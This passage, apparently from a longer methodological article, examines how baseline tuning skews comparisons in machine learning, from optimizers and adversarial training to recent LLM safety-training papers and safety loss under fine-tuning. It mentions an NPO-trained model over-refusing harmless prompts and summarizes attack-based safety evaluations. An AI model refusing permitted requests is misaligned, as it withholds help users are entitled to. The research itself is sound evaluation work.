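Melis and colleagues also tuned the newer designs, so their comparison doesn't favor the LSTM by leaving its competitors under-tuned. Tuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points, NAS by 4.3 and the RHN by 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained little because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, and they consider such tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a model.

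They also retrained the best settings with new seeds to check how much luck was involved. Scores varied by about 0.4 points on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2, and they treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The LSTM's 1.4-point lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is therefore real but not large. The winning runs were only about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, so the winner's curse was mild even after a very long search.

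On a third dataset, Enwik8, where models predict characters, the LSTM and the RHN tied at 1.30 bits per character and NAS scored 1.33. None matched the RHN's published 1.27, most likely because Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long.

Earlier papers had often run Wikitext-2 experiments with settings tuned on Penn Treebank, a text collection of similar size. With these borrowed settings, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, slightly worse than the retuned RHN's 75.6. After tuning on Wikitext-2 itself, the same LSTM scored 65.9. The two collections were different enough that borrowed settings worsened the LSTM's score by about ten points and put it behind the RHN.

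### Why a general optimizer should not lose to a special case

An optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to update a model's weights. The gradient, written g below, measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. Several popular optimizers contain simpler ones as special cases. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, used this fact to test whether published rankings of optimizers were sound.

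Three optimizers are enough for the argument. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps against the gradient with a learning rate η:

θ ← θ − η g

Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, in which older ones fade by a factor γ per step:

v ← γ v + g, then θ ← θ − η v

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

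u ← β₂ u + (1 − β₂) g²

θ ← θ − α c_t m / (√u + ε)

The factor c_t = √(1 − β₂^t) / (1 − β₁^t) corrects for both averages starting at zero. The small number ε was added only to prevent division by zero, and most people leave it at 10^−8.

Momentum contains SGD, because with γ = 0 the two rules are identical. Adam contains Momentum in a weaker sense, since it can come as close to it as one likes. To see this, set β₁ = γ and β₂ = 0. Then √u is just |g|, the size of the current gradient, and m equals (1 − γ) v at every step, because both sums fade at the same rate and differ only by that factor. Now choose the learning rate schedule α = η ε (1 − γ^t) / (1 − γ). Everything cancels except

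θ ← θ − η v / (1 + |g|/ε)

As ε grows, |g|/ε goes to zero and the rule becomes Momentum.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, and Adam's averaging is switched off by setting β₁ and β₂ to zero. With ε = 10^−8, Adam moves both weights by practically the same amount, because it divides each gradient by its own size. With ε = 1,000, the divisor hardly depends on the gradient, so the first weight moves 100 times as far as the second, just as in SGD. Changing ε therefore shifts Adam between these two behaviors, and a researcher who fixes it at 10^−8 has tested only one end of that range.

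Choi and colleagues say that one optimizer includes another if, for every choice of the second optimizer's settings, some sequence of settings makes the first optimizer's updates converge to the second's. The more general optimizer therefore can't do worse on any measure if it is tuned well enough for that measure. For example, Adam has settings that nearly reproduce the updates of Momentum at its best settings. If a study finds Adam clearly behind Momentum, its search either excluded those settings or failed to find them.

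The argument would be true but useless if the necessary settings were so extreme that nobody would find them with a realistic budget. Published experiments seemed to support this objection, since several had found that Adam performed worse than Momentum or SGD.

Choi and colleagues therefore gave each optimizer its own search space and a budget of 10, 50 or 100 random trials, depending on the task. A shared search space would not have been fairer, because hyperparameters with the same name can need very different values in different optimizers. Within the error bars, no optimizer did worse than its own special cases. The best value of ε varied over ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the best result came from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε = 9,475.

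Choi and colleagues then reproduced two earlier optimizer rankings and repeated the comparisons with more hyperparameters tuned. Wilson and colleagues had reported in 2017 that Adam gave worse test error than SGD on an image classifier. Choi and colleagues got the same result when they tuned only the learning rate, as Wilson's group had. When they also tuned momentum and ε, using 24 trials to settle the search space and 16 more inside it, all the optimizers had nearly identical error. Schneider and colleagues had found in 2019 that SGD beat Adam at modelling the text of *War and Peace*. Choi and colleagues got that ranking too when they tuned only the learning rate, but it reversed when they tuned all the hyperparameters.

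Some differences between optimizers remained after tuning. When training a transformer on a large text dataset, well-tuned Adam needed only 60% as many steps as well-tuned Momentum to reach a target error.

The inclusion argument also applies to many safety methods. Fine-tuning with an adjustable penalty includes plain fine-tuning as a special case, because the penalty's strength can be set to zero. If the penalized version does worse than plain fine-tuning, the search probably failed to find good settings. A slightly better result isn't strong evidence for the penalty, because a method that includes its baseline should at least match it, and the extra settings give it more ways to produce a lucky trial.

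### Claimed speedups over AdamW

AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, has long been the default optimizer for language models. By 2025, many papers had proposed replacements that supposedly reached the same loss with less training data or compute. The claimed speedups were about 2× for Sophia, Muon, MARS and several others, and 1.4× for SOAP.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many of these papers had used a weak baseline, often the GPT-3 training recipe with its peak learning rate of 0.0006. For a model of about 100 million parameters, raising only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. The recovered share for a claimed 2× speedup is then about 1.

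They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the passes until no change met that threshold. Because they tuned one setting at a time, some optimizers may still have had room to improve. They ran the full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted between them. For models of 1.2 billion parameters, where a search would have taken too much compute, they fitted formulas to predict good settings from model size and amount of data.

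Speedup here means a ratio of training data. If an optimizer reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4×. Against the tuned baseline, the results were much smaller than the claims:

| Model size | Speedup of the best optimizers over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | up to 1.4× |
| 300 to 520 million | about 1.3× |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1× |

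After tuning, the best new optimizers still beat AdamW, but by a smaller margin. They all use matrix operations to transform the gradient, whereas AdamW scales each weight's gradient separately. Most of the other optimizers that work weight by weight performed about as well as AdamW, and Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speedup no longer led to better scores on downstream tests. With the longest training, AdamW averaged 67.15, Muon 66.98 and NAdamW, another variant of Adam, 66.70.

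Wen and colleagues point out that SOAP's reported gain of 1.4× was the closest to what they measured. SOAP was also one of the few papers to run a separate search for the baseline. This is only one case, but it suggests that readers can learn something about the size of a claimed gain just from how the baseline was tuned.

Using the same settings for every optimizer, as many papers had done to be fair, was also unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW.

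A later paper, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (December 2025), disputes how quickly the advantage shrinks with model size. It uses different rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as models grow. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4× ahead of a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

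If that is right, part of the decline Wen and colleagues saw came from less suitable settings for the new optimizers at the largest model size. Their check doesn't rule this out, because they confirmed their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. This gives AdamW, the baseline, a slight advantage over optimizers whose settings were only extrapolated.

The sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again reports a gain of about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version that holds the norms of the weight matrices fixed reached 20–30%, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, the modified version's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but both runs used settings chosen by hand.

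Small models almost certainly learn more from the same data when trained with Muon than with AdamW. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned the learning rate of both optimizers for each model size and data budget. At 60 million parameters, loss was 0.03 to 0.20 nats lower with Muon (a nat is a unit of prediction loss).

Whether Muon also saves time depends on the implementation. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tried 23 settings per optimizer on each of four small tasks, then ran the chosen settings with five seeds. When both optimizers trained on the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. When they trained for the same amount of time, AdamW was 3–7% better on the two language tasks, because the standard Muon code used in the study ran at less than half of AdamW's speed there. Wen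 and colleagues compare optimizers at equal amounts of data because a good implementation can reduce Muon's overhead per step to under 10%.

The same experiment shows how a small tuning budget can hurt a new method more than its baseline. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how far the best of a few randomly chosen settings would fall short of the best of all 23:

| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
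| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Muon would lose about six percentage points more than AdamW to bad tuning if each were tried with a single setting, and about half a point more if each were tried with ten. These figures depend on which 23 settings were in the pool, and a wider pool would make both columns worse.

### Choosing a baseline for methods that need no tuning

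Some optimizers are designed to estimate a good learning rate during training, so that users don't have to set one. The right baseline for them isn't obvious. AdamW with default settings would be too easy to beat, but tuning it separately for each task would make it too hard a baseline for methods meant to work without such tuning.

Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, gave every method one configuration for eight tasks from the AlgoPerf benchmark, which include image classification, speech recognition and translation. To find it, they drew 200 random settings and trained on all eight tasks with each. They then retrained the three most promising settings with five seeds and kept the best. For the main contenders, they ran this search at three training lengths, for a total of 4,800 training runs per method, not counting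 reruns. AdamW and NAdamW had the same number of trials as the new methods, although their search also had to cover the learning rate.

With the defaults from their papers or code, only one of the new methods reached any of the benchmark's targets, and only on one task. After the search, the two best, Prodigy and Mechanic, reached the targets on four or five tasks. The benchmark's score, which rewards reaching many targets quickly, was 0.498 for AdamW, 0.480 for NAdamW, 0.477 for Prodigy and 0.469 for Mechanic.

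In this case, tuning helped the new methods close some of the gap, because their defaults had been poor, but it did not put them ahead. The order of the top four is uncertain, though. AdamW's three finalists at its best training length scored 0.498, 0.248 and 0.125, and its best score at any other length was 0.276, so its first place depends on one of the 600 settings tried. Kasimbeg and colleagues also used the same eight tasks to choose the settings and to compare the methods, so it is unclear how well any of these settings would work on a new task.

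Safety researchers face the same choice of baseline. If developers will use a defence with one fixed configuration on many models, the fair baseline is plain fine-tuning with one carefully chosen configuration, rather than default settings or a new search for each model.

### Adversarial training and the number of epochs

The closest of these cases to safety training is adversarial training, which aims to make image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing each pixel slightly, by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 in the usual test. Adversarial training teaches the model with such altered images. It minimizes the worst loss that an allowed change δ can cause:

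minimize over θ: the sum over training images of max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ)

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly, so the standard method approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts with a small random change to the image. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, cuts the total change back to the permitted size, and repeats these two steps several times. The model trains on the resulting image. Robust error is the share of test images the model gets wrong under such an attack.

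TRADES, a newer method that adds a term to balance accuracy on clean images against robustness, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Many people considered this a substantial advance over plain PGD training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) retrained a model with plain PGD and measured its robust error after every epoch. The error fell to 43.2% soon after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training.

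The plain method, used as the baseline, had been trained for too many epochs, while TRADES had been trained for a well-chosen number. The public code for TRADES stopped at epoch 76, one epoch after its learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

The error was 51.4% for the default baseline, 43.4% for TRADES and 43.2% for the baseline with early stopping, so the recovered share is 1.03. With the same network and attack as the TRADES paper, Rice and colleagues measured 42.3% for the plain method, slightly better than TRADES.

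That comparison used the epoch with the lowest test error, which favours lucky epochs. The effect was small. On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training. This gave a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the epoch that did best on the test set.

Adding 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier did improve on early stopping, lowering the smaller network's robust error to 40.2% at its best epoch. Other remedies for overfitting, such as stronger weight decay or mixing images together, gave no significant gain over early stopping.

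### Weight decay, and the part of the lead that came back

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that TRADES did have some real advantage. They listed the settings of 21 papers on adversarial training and found little agreement. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, and weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. TRADES had used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues had used 0.0005 for the plain method.

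This small difference matters a lot. Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks.

| Weight decay | Plain PGD training | TRADES | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% | 2.2 points |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% | 1.6 points |

With equal weight decay, TRADES leads by about two points. If only TRADES gets the better value, its lead grows to 5.1 points. If only the plain method gets it, the plain method wins by 1.3 points. A researcher could publish any of these results without making a coding error. TRADES was also about two points less accurate on clean images.

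Weight decay is also easy to overlook, because it hardly affects accuracy on clean images. With weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, the plain method's clean accuracy was 85.9%, 86.1% and 86.1%, while its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 49.5%, 52.1% and 56.6%. Someone tuning the baseline for clean accuracy would have had no reason to choose 0.0005 over 0.0002, and would have lost up to seven points of robustness. The same could happen in safety fine-tuning, where researchers commonly take the learning rate and number of epochs from work that measured only task performance.

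Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and caution that their preferred settings may not carry over to other datasets. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) also found that robustness is sensitive to basic settings. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness by up to 64% against transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the altered image on a different model. Raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against query attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly probes the target model. A baseline tuned against one of these attacks may therefore be badly tuned against the other, and the ranking of two defences could depend on which attack the researchers used for tuning.

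Researchers still set up baselines in different ways. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) keeps the method-specific settings from each baseline's original paper but gives all methods the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of the proposed one. This rules out the mismatch that misled readers about TRADES, but it can still favour the new method if the shared values suit it best. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, reports spending at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning its own method. It also keeps its own settings fixed across datasets but allows the baselines' settings to vary, which gives the baselines the advantage in tuning.

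## How recent safety papers set up their baselines

Researchers rarely retune a language-model safety paper's baselines after publication, so readers usually have to judge the comparison from the paper's appendix. A good appendix lists each method's settings, the ranges searched and the score used to choose the final settings, so readers can also see whether the new method was tuned for longer than the baselines. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how much practice varies, but they are too few to show how common each practice is.

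### A search for the new method, one setting for each baseline

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, propose RepBend, a fine-tuning method that acts on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It minimizes

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β S + γ D

Here v_s is how far the activations on safe text have moved from those of the original model, and v_u is the same for harmful text. Training keeps v_s small and makes v_u large. S measures how similar the activations on different harmful prompts are, and rewarding this similarity encourages a uniform refusal. D measures how far the model's predictions on safe prompts have drifted. The weights α, β and γ balance these terms, so RepBend has three more hyperparameters than plain fine-tuning, plus the choice of layers.

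Yousefpour and colleagues searched three batch sizes, three learning rates, four training lengths, five values for each of the three weights, and three groups of layers for their own method. A full grid would have 13,500 combinations, though they presumably ran only part of it. Each baseline got a single configuration, usually with the default batch size of 16 and learning rate of 0.00005. Exceptions included Circuit Breaker, an earlier method that also changes activations, which had a learning rate of 0.0001. NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains a model away from harmful answers, ran for 600 steps on Mistral 7B and 150 on Llama 3 8B, so somebody probably adjusted the number of steps by hand.

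Averaged over eight kinds of attack, RepBend's harmful response rate was 3.2% on Mistral and 3.1% on Llama 3. The best baselines were NPO on Mistral, with 5.8%, and the public version of Circuit Breaker on Llama 3, with 8.0%. But NPO was safer than RepBend against attacks that need no access to the model's internals, with rates of 1.2% versus 3.5% on Mistral and 1.1% versus 3.0% on Llama 3. Its weakness was refusing too much. On Llama 3, it answered only 43% of a set of harmless prompts that look like attacks, while RepBend answered 89%. A single configuration shows only one point on NPO's trade-off between safety and usefulness, and fewer training steps or a different learning rate might have given a better one.

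The two versions of Circuit Breaker give a rough idea of how much a baseline's setup matters. Yousefpour and colleagues tested the public models released by its inventors and also retrained the method themselves. They combined safety, willingness to answer harmless prompts, and general capability into one overall score:

| Overall score (higher is better) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
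| Circuit Breaker, public model | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Circuit Breaker, retrained | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| RepBend | 81.2 | 83.1 |

If we treat the public model as the default baseline, retraining gives a recovered share of 0.49 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama 3. Some of this is probably due to different training examples rather than tuning. On safety alone, retraining made Circuit Breaker worse, raising its harmful response rate on Mistral from 11.7% to 19.2%. Yousefpour and colleagues deserve credit for reporting both versions, since comparing against only the public model would have shown a much larger overall gain.

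They also acknowledge that RepBend can be sensitive to its settings, especially the loss weights. But on two further models, they kept the weights and layers fixed and tuned only the learning rate and number of steps. The harmful response rate on one benchmark still fell from 28.7% to 1.3% for Gemma 2 2B and from 33.1% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5 14B. RepBend therefore seems to work without the full search, but this experiment included no competing methods, so it doesn't show how much of RepBend's lead over them came from tuning.

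### Settings copied from earlier papers

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives each baseline the training settings from its original paper. The paper's method, ThinkSafe, restores safety in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and often become less safe when developers train them to reason. The model generates its own training examples. ThinkSafe adds an instruction to each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. A separate safety classifier discards unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction.

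The table shows the average of three harmful response rates and the rate of refusing harmless prompts, so lower is better. SafeChain and STAR-1 are baselines that train on safe reasoning written by a larger model.

| Model | Before safety training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2 | 45.3 | 41.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3 | 37.6 | 25.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.6 | 31.6 | 20.4 | 5.1 |
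| Qwen3 8B | 19.6 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.2 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 | 33.7 | 13.6 | 19.1 |

ThinkSafe had the best average on six of the seven models, often by a wide margin. SafeChain improved all three DeepSeek models but made three of the four Qwen3 models less safe than they were with no safety training. The cause may be its data, which came from DeepSeek-R1, or settings that don't suit Qwen3. Beating a baseline that makes models less safe is weak evidence for a new method. STAR-1 is a more demanding comparison, and ThinkSafe still leads it by 11 to 15 points on the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the three where the gap is larger.

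Copying the inventors' settings for a baseline draws on their knowledge of the method and keeps researchers from choosing bad settings for a competitor, deliberately or not. It also requires fewer training runs. Lee and colleagues compare five baselines on seven models, which takes 35 runs with copied settings and 1,750 with 50 tuning trials for each baseline on each model.

The main objection to copying the inventors' settings is that the model, data or score may have changed since they chose them. For example, settings borrowed from Penn Treebank worsened the LSTM's results on Wikitext-2. Papers also rarely copy every setting. Lee and colleagues use the same kind of LoRA adapter and a batch size of 8 for every method, and a learning rate chosen for a different batch size or more trainable weights may no longer be right.

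A small search that includes the copied setting would answer much of this objection. Its best validation score can't be worse than the copied setting's, and it shows whether that setting is still good. When researchers can't run even a small search, they can at least check that their baseline reproduces a result from its original paper.

Some of Lee and colleagues' comparisons hold more constant. SafeChain and ThinkSafe use the same prompts and both train for three epochs, so the main difference is where the responses came from. Another experiment has the model answer harmful prompts without the refusal instruction, then filters the responses. On Qwen3 8B, this version averaged 21.3, slightly worse than no safety training, while ThinkSafe averaged 4.5.

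The data filter in this second comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage. Following SafeChain's procedure, Lee and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. If a model answers a prompt safely half the time, this rule keeps the prompt with a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3%, compared with 50% if only one response were sampled. The rule therefore discards most of the prompts the model could have learned from, and a looser filter might have made this baseline considerably stronger.

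### Different data and budgets, openly declared

Online reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO are hard baselines to match because they generate new responses throughout training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with ESPG, its own method for making a reasoning model safer, and says that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

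ESPG uses an evolution strategy (ES) to train the model's weights. Each iteration adds random noise to the weights to make 30 variants, scores their responses, and moves the weights toward the variants that did best. Unlike CMA-ES, it doesn't adapt the shape of the noise. An anchor pulls the weights back toward their starting values. Every training prompt includes a safety instruction, called the guardrail, which the test prompts leave out. The plain ES baseline is the same method with the anchor strength set to 0 instead of 10.

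All three methods started from VibeThinker-3B, which gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time on the test prompts and solved 93.0% of a set of mathematics problems.

| | ES | ESPG | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts (harmful/harmless) | 15/15 | 15/15 | 800/200 |
| Responses generated in training | 90,000 | 90,000 | 19,200 |
| Arithmetic operations, without the judge | 3.4 × 10^17 | 3.7 × 10^17 | 4.4 × 10^17 |
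| Harmful response rate | 13.8% | 9.9% | 15.2% |
| Change in points (95% interval) | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Mathematics accuracy | 91.5% | 92.5% | 88.0% |

The comparison between ESPG and plain ES is fairly well controlled, and the anchor lowered the harmful response rate by 3.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). But each method had only one training run, and the interval covers variation between prompts, not between training seeds. Both methods also used the same learning rate. Since an anchor limits how far the weights move, a lower learning rate might have given plain ES some of the same benefit.

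The comparison with GRPO is much harder to interpret. GRPO used slightly more computation but generated about a fifth as many responses, from a different set of prompts. It learns by comparing eight responses to the same prompt, so it learns little from a prompt the model already answers safely every time. When sampled once per prompt, VibeThinker had answered 583 of GRPO's 800 harmful prompts safely. It had answered about half of the harmful prompts for ES and ESPG safely.

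GRPO also had the highest average reward during training, at 0.855 against 0.793 for ES and 0.784 for ESPG. It therefore did well on its training prompts with the guardrail in place, but the improvement did not carry over to the test. Latif and colleagues put some effort into the baseline, trying GRPO with between 30 and 800 prompts before settling on 1,000. Still, the result supports a claim about ESPG on this model, not a general advantage of evolution strategies over GRPO. Even that claim is somewhat less secure because earlier versions of the experiment used the same 200 test prompts.

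Lee and colleagues also compare ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3 0.6B and report training time. ThinkSafe reached a safety average of 29.6 after 2.6 hours of training and 0.45 hours of data generation. GRPO reached 37.0 after 21.3 hours, with slightly better reasoning (45.7% against 44.0%). Because the generated data can be reused, eight ThinkSafe runs take about as long as one GRPO run. Equal compute would let a researcher try eight settings for ThinkSafe and one for GRPO, whereas an equal number of trials would give GRPO about eight times the training time. The choice of budget could easily matter more here than the choice of search algorithm.

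### A sweep for each baseline

Of the four papers, *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) treats baselines most thoroughly. It uses safe reinforcement learning to train simulated robots to walk while falling as rarely as possible. A separate recovery controller takes over when the robot leaves a safe region around its upright pose. The robot's own policy doesn't choose the actions during a recovery, which creates a problem for learning. SafeExplorer therefore leaves those steps out of the usual policy update and imitates the controller only when a recovery succeeds.

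The Recovery RL and Safe Legged baselines use the same controller, and both record the action that the robot's own policy would have taken. The Safe Legged version also subtracts a penalty from the reward. Both are simplified adaptations of published methods. The Recovery RL version, for instance, lacks the original's learned predictor of danger.

Daneshmand and colleagues did no baseline-specific tuning for their main comparison. In a separate sweep, they varied one hyperparameter per baseline over three values around its default. This was the final radius of the safe region for Recovery RL and the penalty size for Safe Legged. The table gives their reported means and standard deviations over ten seeds, except for one row with nine. HalfCheetah and Ant are standard simulated bodies, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot.

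| Robot | Method and setting | Falls in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Recovery RL, radius 2.0 (default) | 2,852 ± 4,883 | 1,500 |
| | Recovery RL, radius 4.0 (best) | 1,557 ± 2,905 | 3,544 |
| | Safe Legged, penalty 1.0 (default) | 943 ± 1,582 | 3,415 |
| | Safe Legged, penalty 3.0 (best) | 738 ± 932 | 4,427 |
| | SafeExplorer | 15.3 ± 14.7 | 3,855 ± 958 |
| Ant | Recovery RL, radius 0.2 (best of both baselines) | 15,628 ± 7,280 | 103 |
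| | SafeExplorer | 866 ± 718 | 2,698 ± 237 |
| Go1 | Recovery RL, radius 0.05 | 1,566 ± 1,033 | 3,088 ± 817 |
| | Recovery RL, radius 0.1 (default) | 2,132 ± 2,164 | 2,895 ± 753 |
| | Recovery RL, radius 0.2 | 2,963 ± 1,911 | 3,808 ± 911 |
| | Safe Legged, penalty 0.3 (nine seeds) | 3,651 ± 1,792 | 2,056 ± 366 |
| | Safe Legged, penalty 1.0 (default) | 4,573 ± 1,792 | 1,977 ± 335 |
| | Safe Legged, penalty 3.0 (best) | 2,314 ± 777 | 2,513 ± 243 |
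| | SafeExplorer | 830 ± 216 | 5,509 ± 155 |

No tuned baseline beat SafeExplorer on both falls and reward. Safe Legged earned more reward on HalfCheetah, but the difference is within one standard deviation, and it had 48 times as many falls. On Ant, neither baseline learned to walk properly at any setting. On Go1, the best of 59 baseline runs earned a reward of 5,196, just below the 5,214 of SafeExplorer's worst run. SafeExplorer's advantage on falls is less certain on Go1, because two of the three Recovery RL settings don't differ significantly from it.

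Tuning helped the baselines. For Safe Legged on Go1, the recovered share is 0.60 for falls and 0.15 for reward. For Recovery RL on Go1, the largest radius gives a recovered share of 0.35 for reward, so most of the reward gain remains. That radius also causes more falls than the default.

Some of the apparent improvement in falls may be chance. On HalfCheetah, Recovery RL with its default radius averaged 1,298 falls in the main comparison but 2,852 in the sweep. This difference between two batches with the same settings is larger than the drop from 2,852 to 1,557 within the sweep.

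SafeExplorer itself got a slightly longer search. Daneshmand and colleagues tried five values for the weight of its imitation term on HalfCheetah and Ant, and chose 0.001 mainly because it gave few falls. Even with the worst of the five values, SafeExplorer averaged 236 falls on HalfCheetah, compared with 738 for the best tuned baseline. On Ant, its lowest average reward was 1,010, about ten times the best baseline's. Its advantage over these two baselines therefore doesn't depend on a lucky choice of that weight.

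### What one hyperparameter leaves untested

The sweep fixed the learning rate, batch size and other general training settings at values from a standard implementation of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm underlying SafeExplorer and both adapted baselines. Settings that work for all three methods may still suit one better than the others. The sweep tried only three penalty values, so any value that beats the default is at the edge of the range, and a larger penalty might have improved Safe Legged further.

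Testing three values with ten seeds each takes 30 runs per baseline and robot. That would be enough for almost four generations of CMA-ES over four hyperparameters if each candidate were run once. However, the number of falls varies so much between seeds that CMA-ES would often rank the candidates wrongly based on single runs.

Daneshmand and colleagues didn't run hyperparameter sweeps for their other three baselines, which were plain PPO and two algorithms that maximize reward under a limit on falls, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The headline result, that SafeExplorer reduces falls by a factor of 21 to 255, compares it with untuned PPO. SafeExplorer also has a recovery controller, which PPO lacks, and training that controller causes more falls. If all of these are counted against one training run, the reduction factor shrinks from 255 to 21 on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2.0 on Ant and from 21 to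 2.8 on Go1. If later runs reuse the controller, these falls can be divided among them.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian mostly used a software library's default settings. Their limit was 0.05 falls per episode, but on Go1 they ended at 0.96 and 0.38. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that under-tuning can't explain this, because the algorithms failed to meet their own limit, but under-tuning could cause that failure. PPO-Lagrangian raises the penalty for falling while falls exceed the limit, and if the penalty rises too slowly, training can end before the robot learns to comply. A search over the penalty's learning rate would test this. A second experiment, which counted every step outside the safe region as a cost, is more convincing. PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Go1 rose to 4,498, but the robot still fell at least 10,208 times, compared with 830 for SafeExplorer.

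Some unlearning papers go further and run a separate hyperparameter search for each method. The comparison can still be biased, as the last row of the table shows.

| Practice | Example | Bias it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the new method, one setting per baseline | Yousefpour and colleagues | Favours the new method, especially if the baselines are sensitive to their settings |
| Settings copied from the original papers | Lee and colleagues | Usually favours the new method when the model, data or score has changed |
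| Different data and budgets | Latif and colleagues, for GRPO | Can favour either side, and leaves the cause of the difference unknown |
| Sweep of one hyperparameter per baseline | Daneshmand and colleagues, for two baselines | Favours the new method if the fixed settings or the narrow range hold the baselines back |
| Separate search over the main settings of every method | Some unlearning papers | Favours methods with few settings when the budget is small, or whichever method has the better-chosen ranges |

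## Fine-tuning on harmless data: how much safety plain tuning keeps

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how much safety a chat model loses when fine-tuned on harmless examples in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, for one epoch on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate its answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The share of answers rated 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, a similar dataset, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%.

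Researchers have since proposed defences that mix safety examples into the training data, penalize changes to the weights, or, like SafeLoRA, edit the weights afterwards. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty in *SafeTune*, a software library for comparing them. They complain that a typical paper tests its method on its own weakened model, with its own judge and baselines. Plain fine-tuning is the natural baseline for all of these methods, so it matters how much safety a model keeps when someone tunes the plain method well.

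Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage to safety that earlier papers had treated as unavoidable.

### The experiment

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, a dataset of about 14,000 examples. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and the number of gradient accumulation steps (how many batches of gradients the optimizer adds up before it changes the weights). The default was a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8 on each of two GPUs. They used extra epochs with settings that slow down learning, so that a model would not be safer just because it had learned less.

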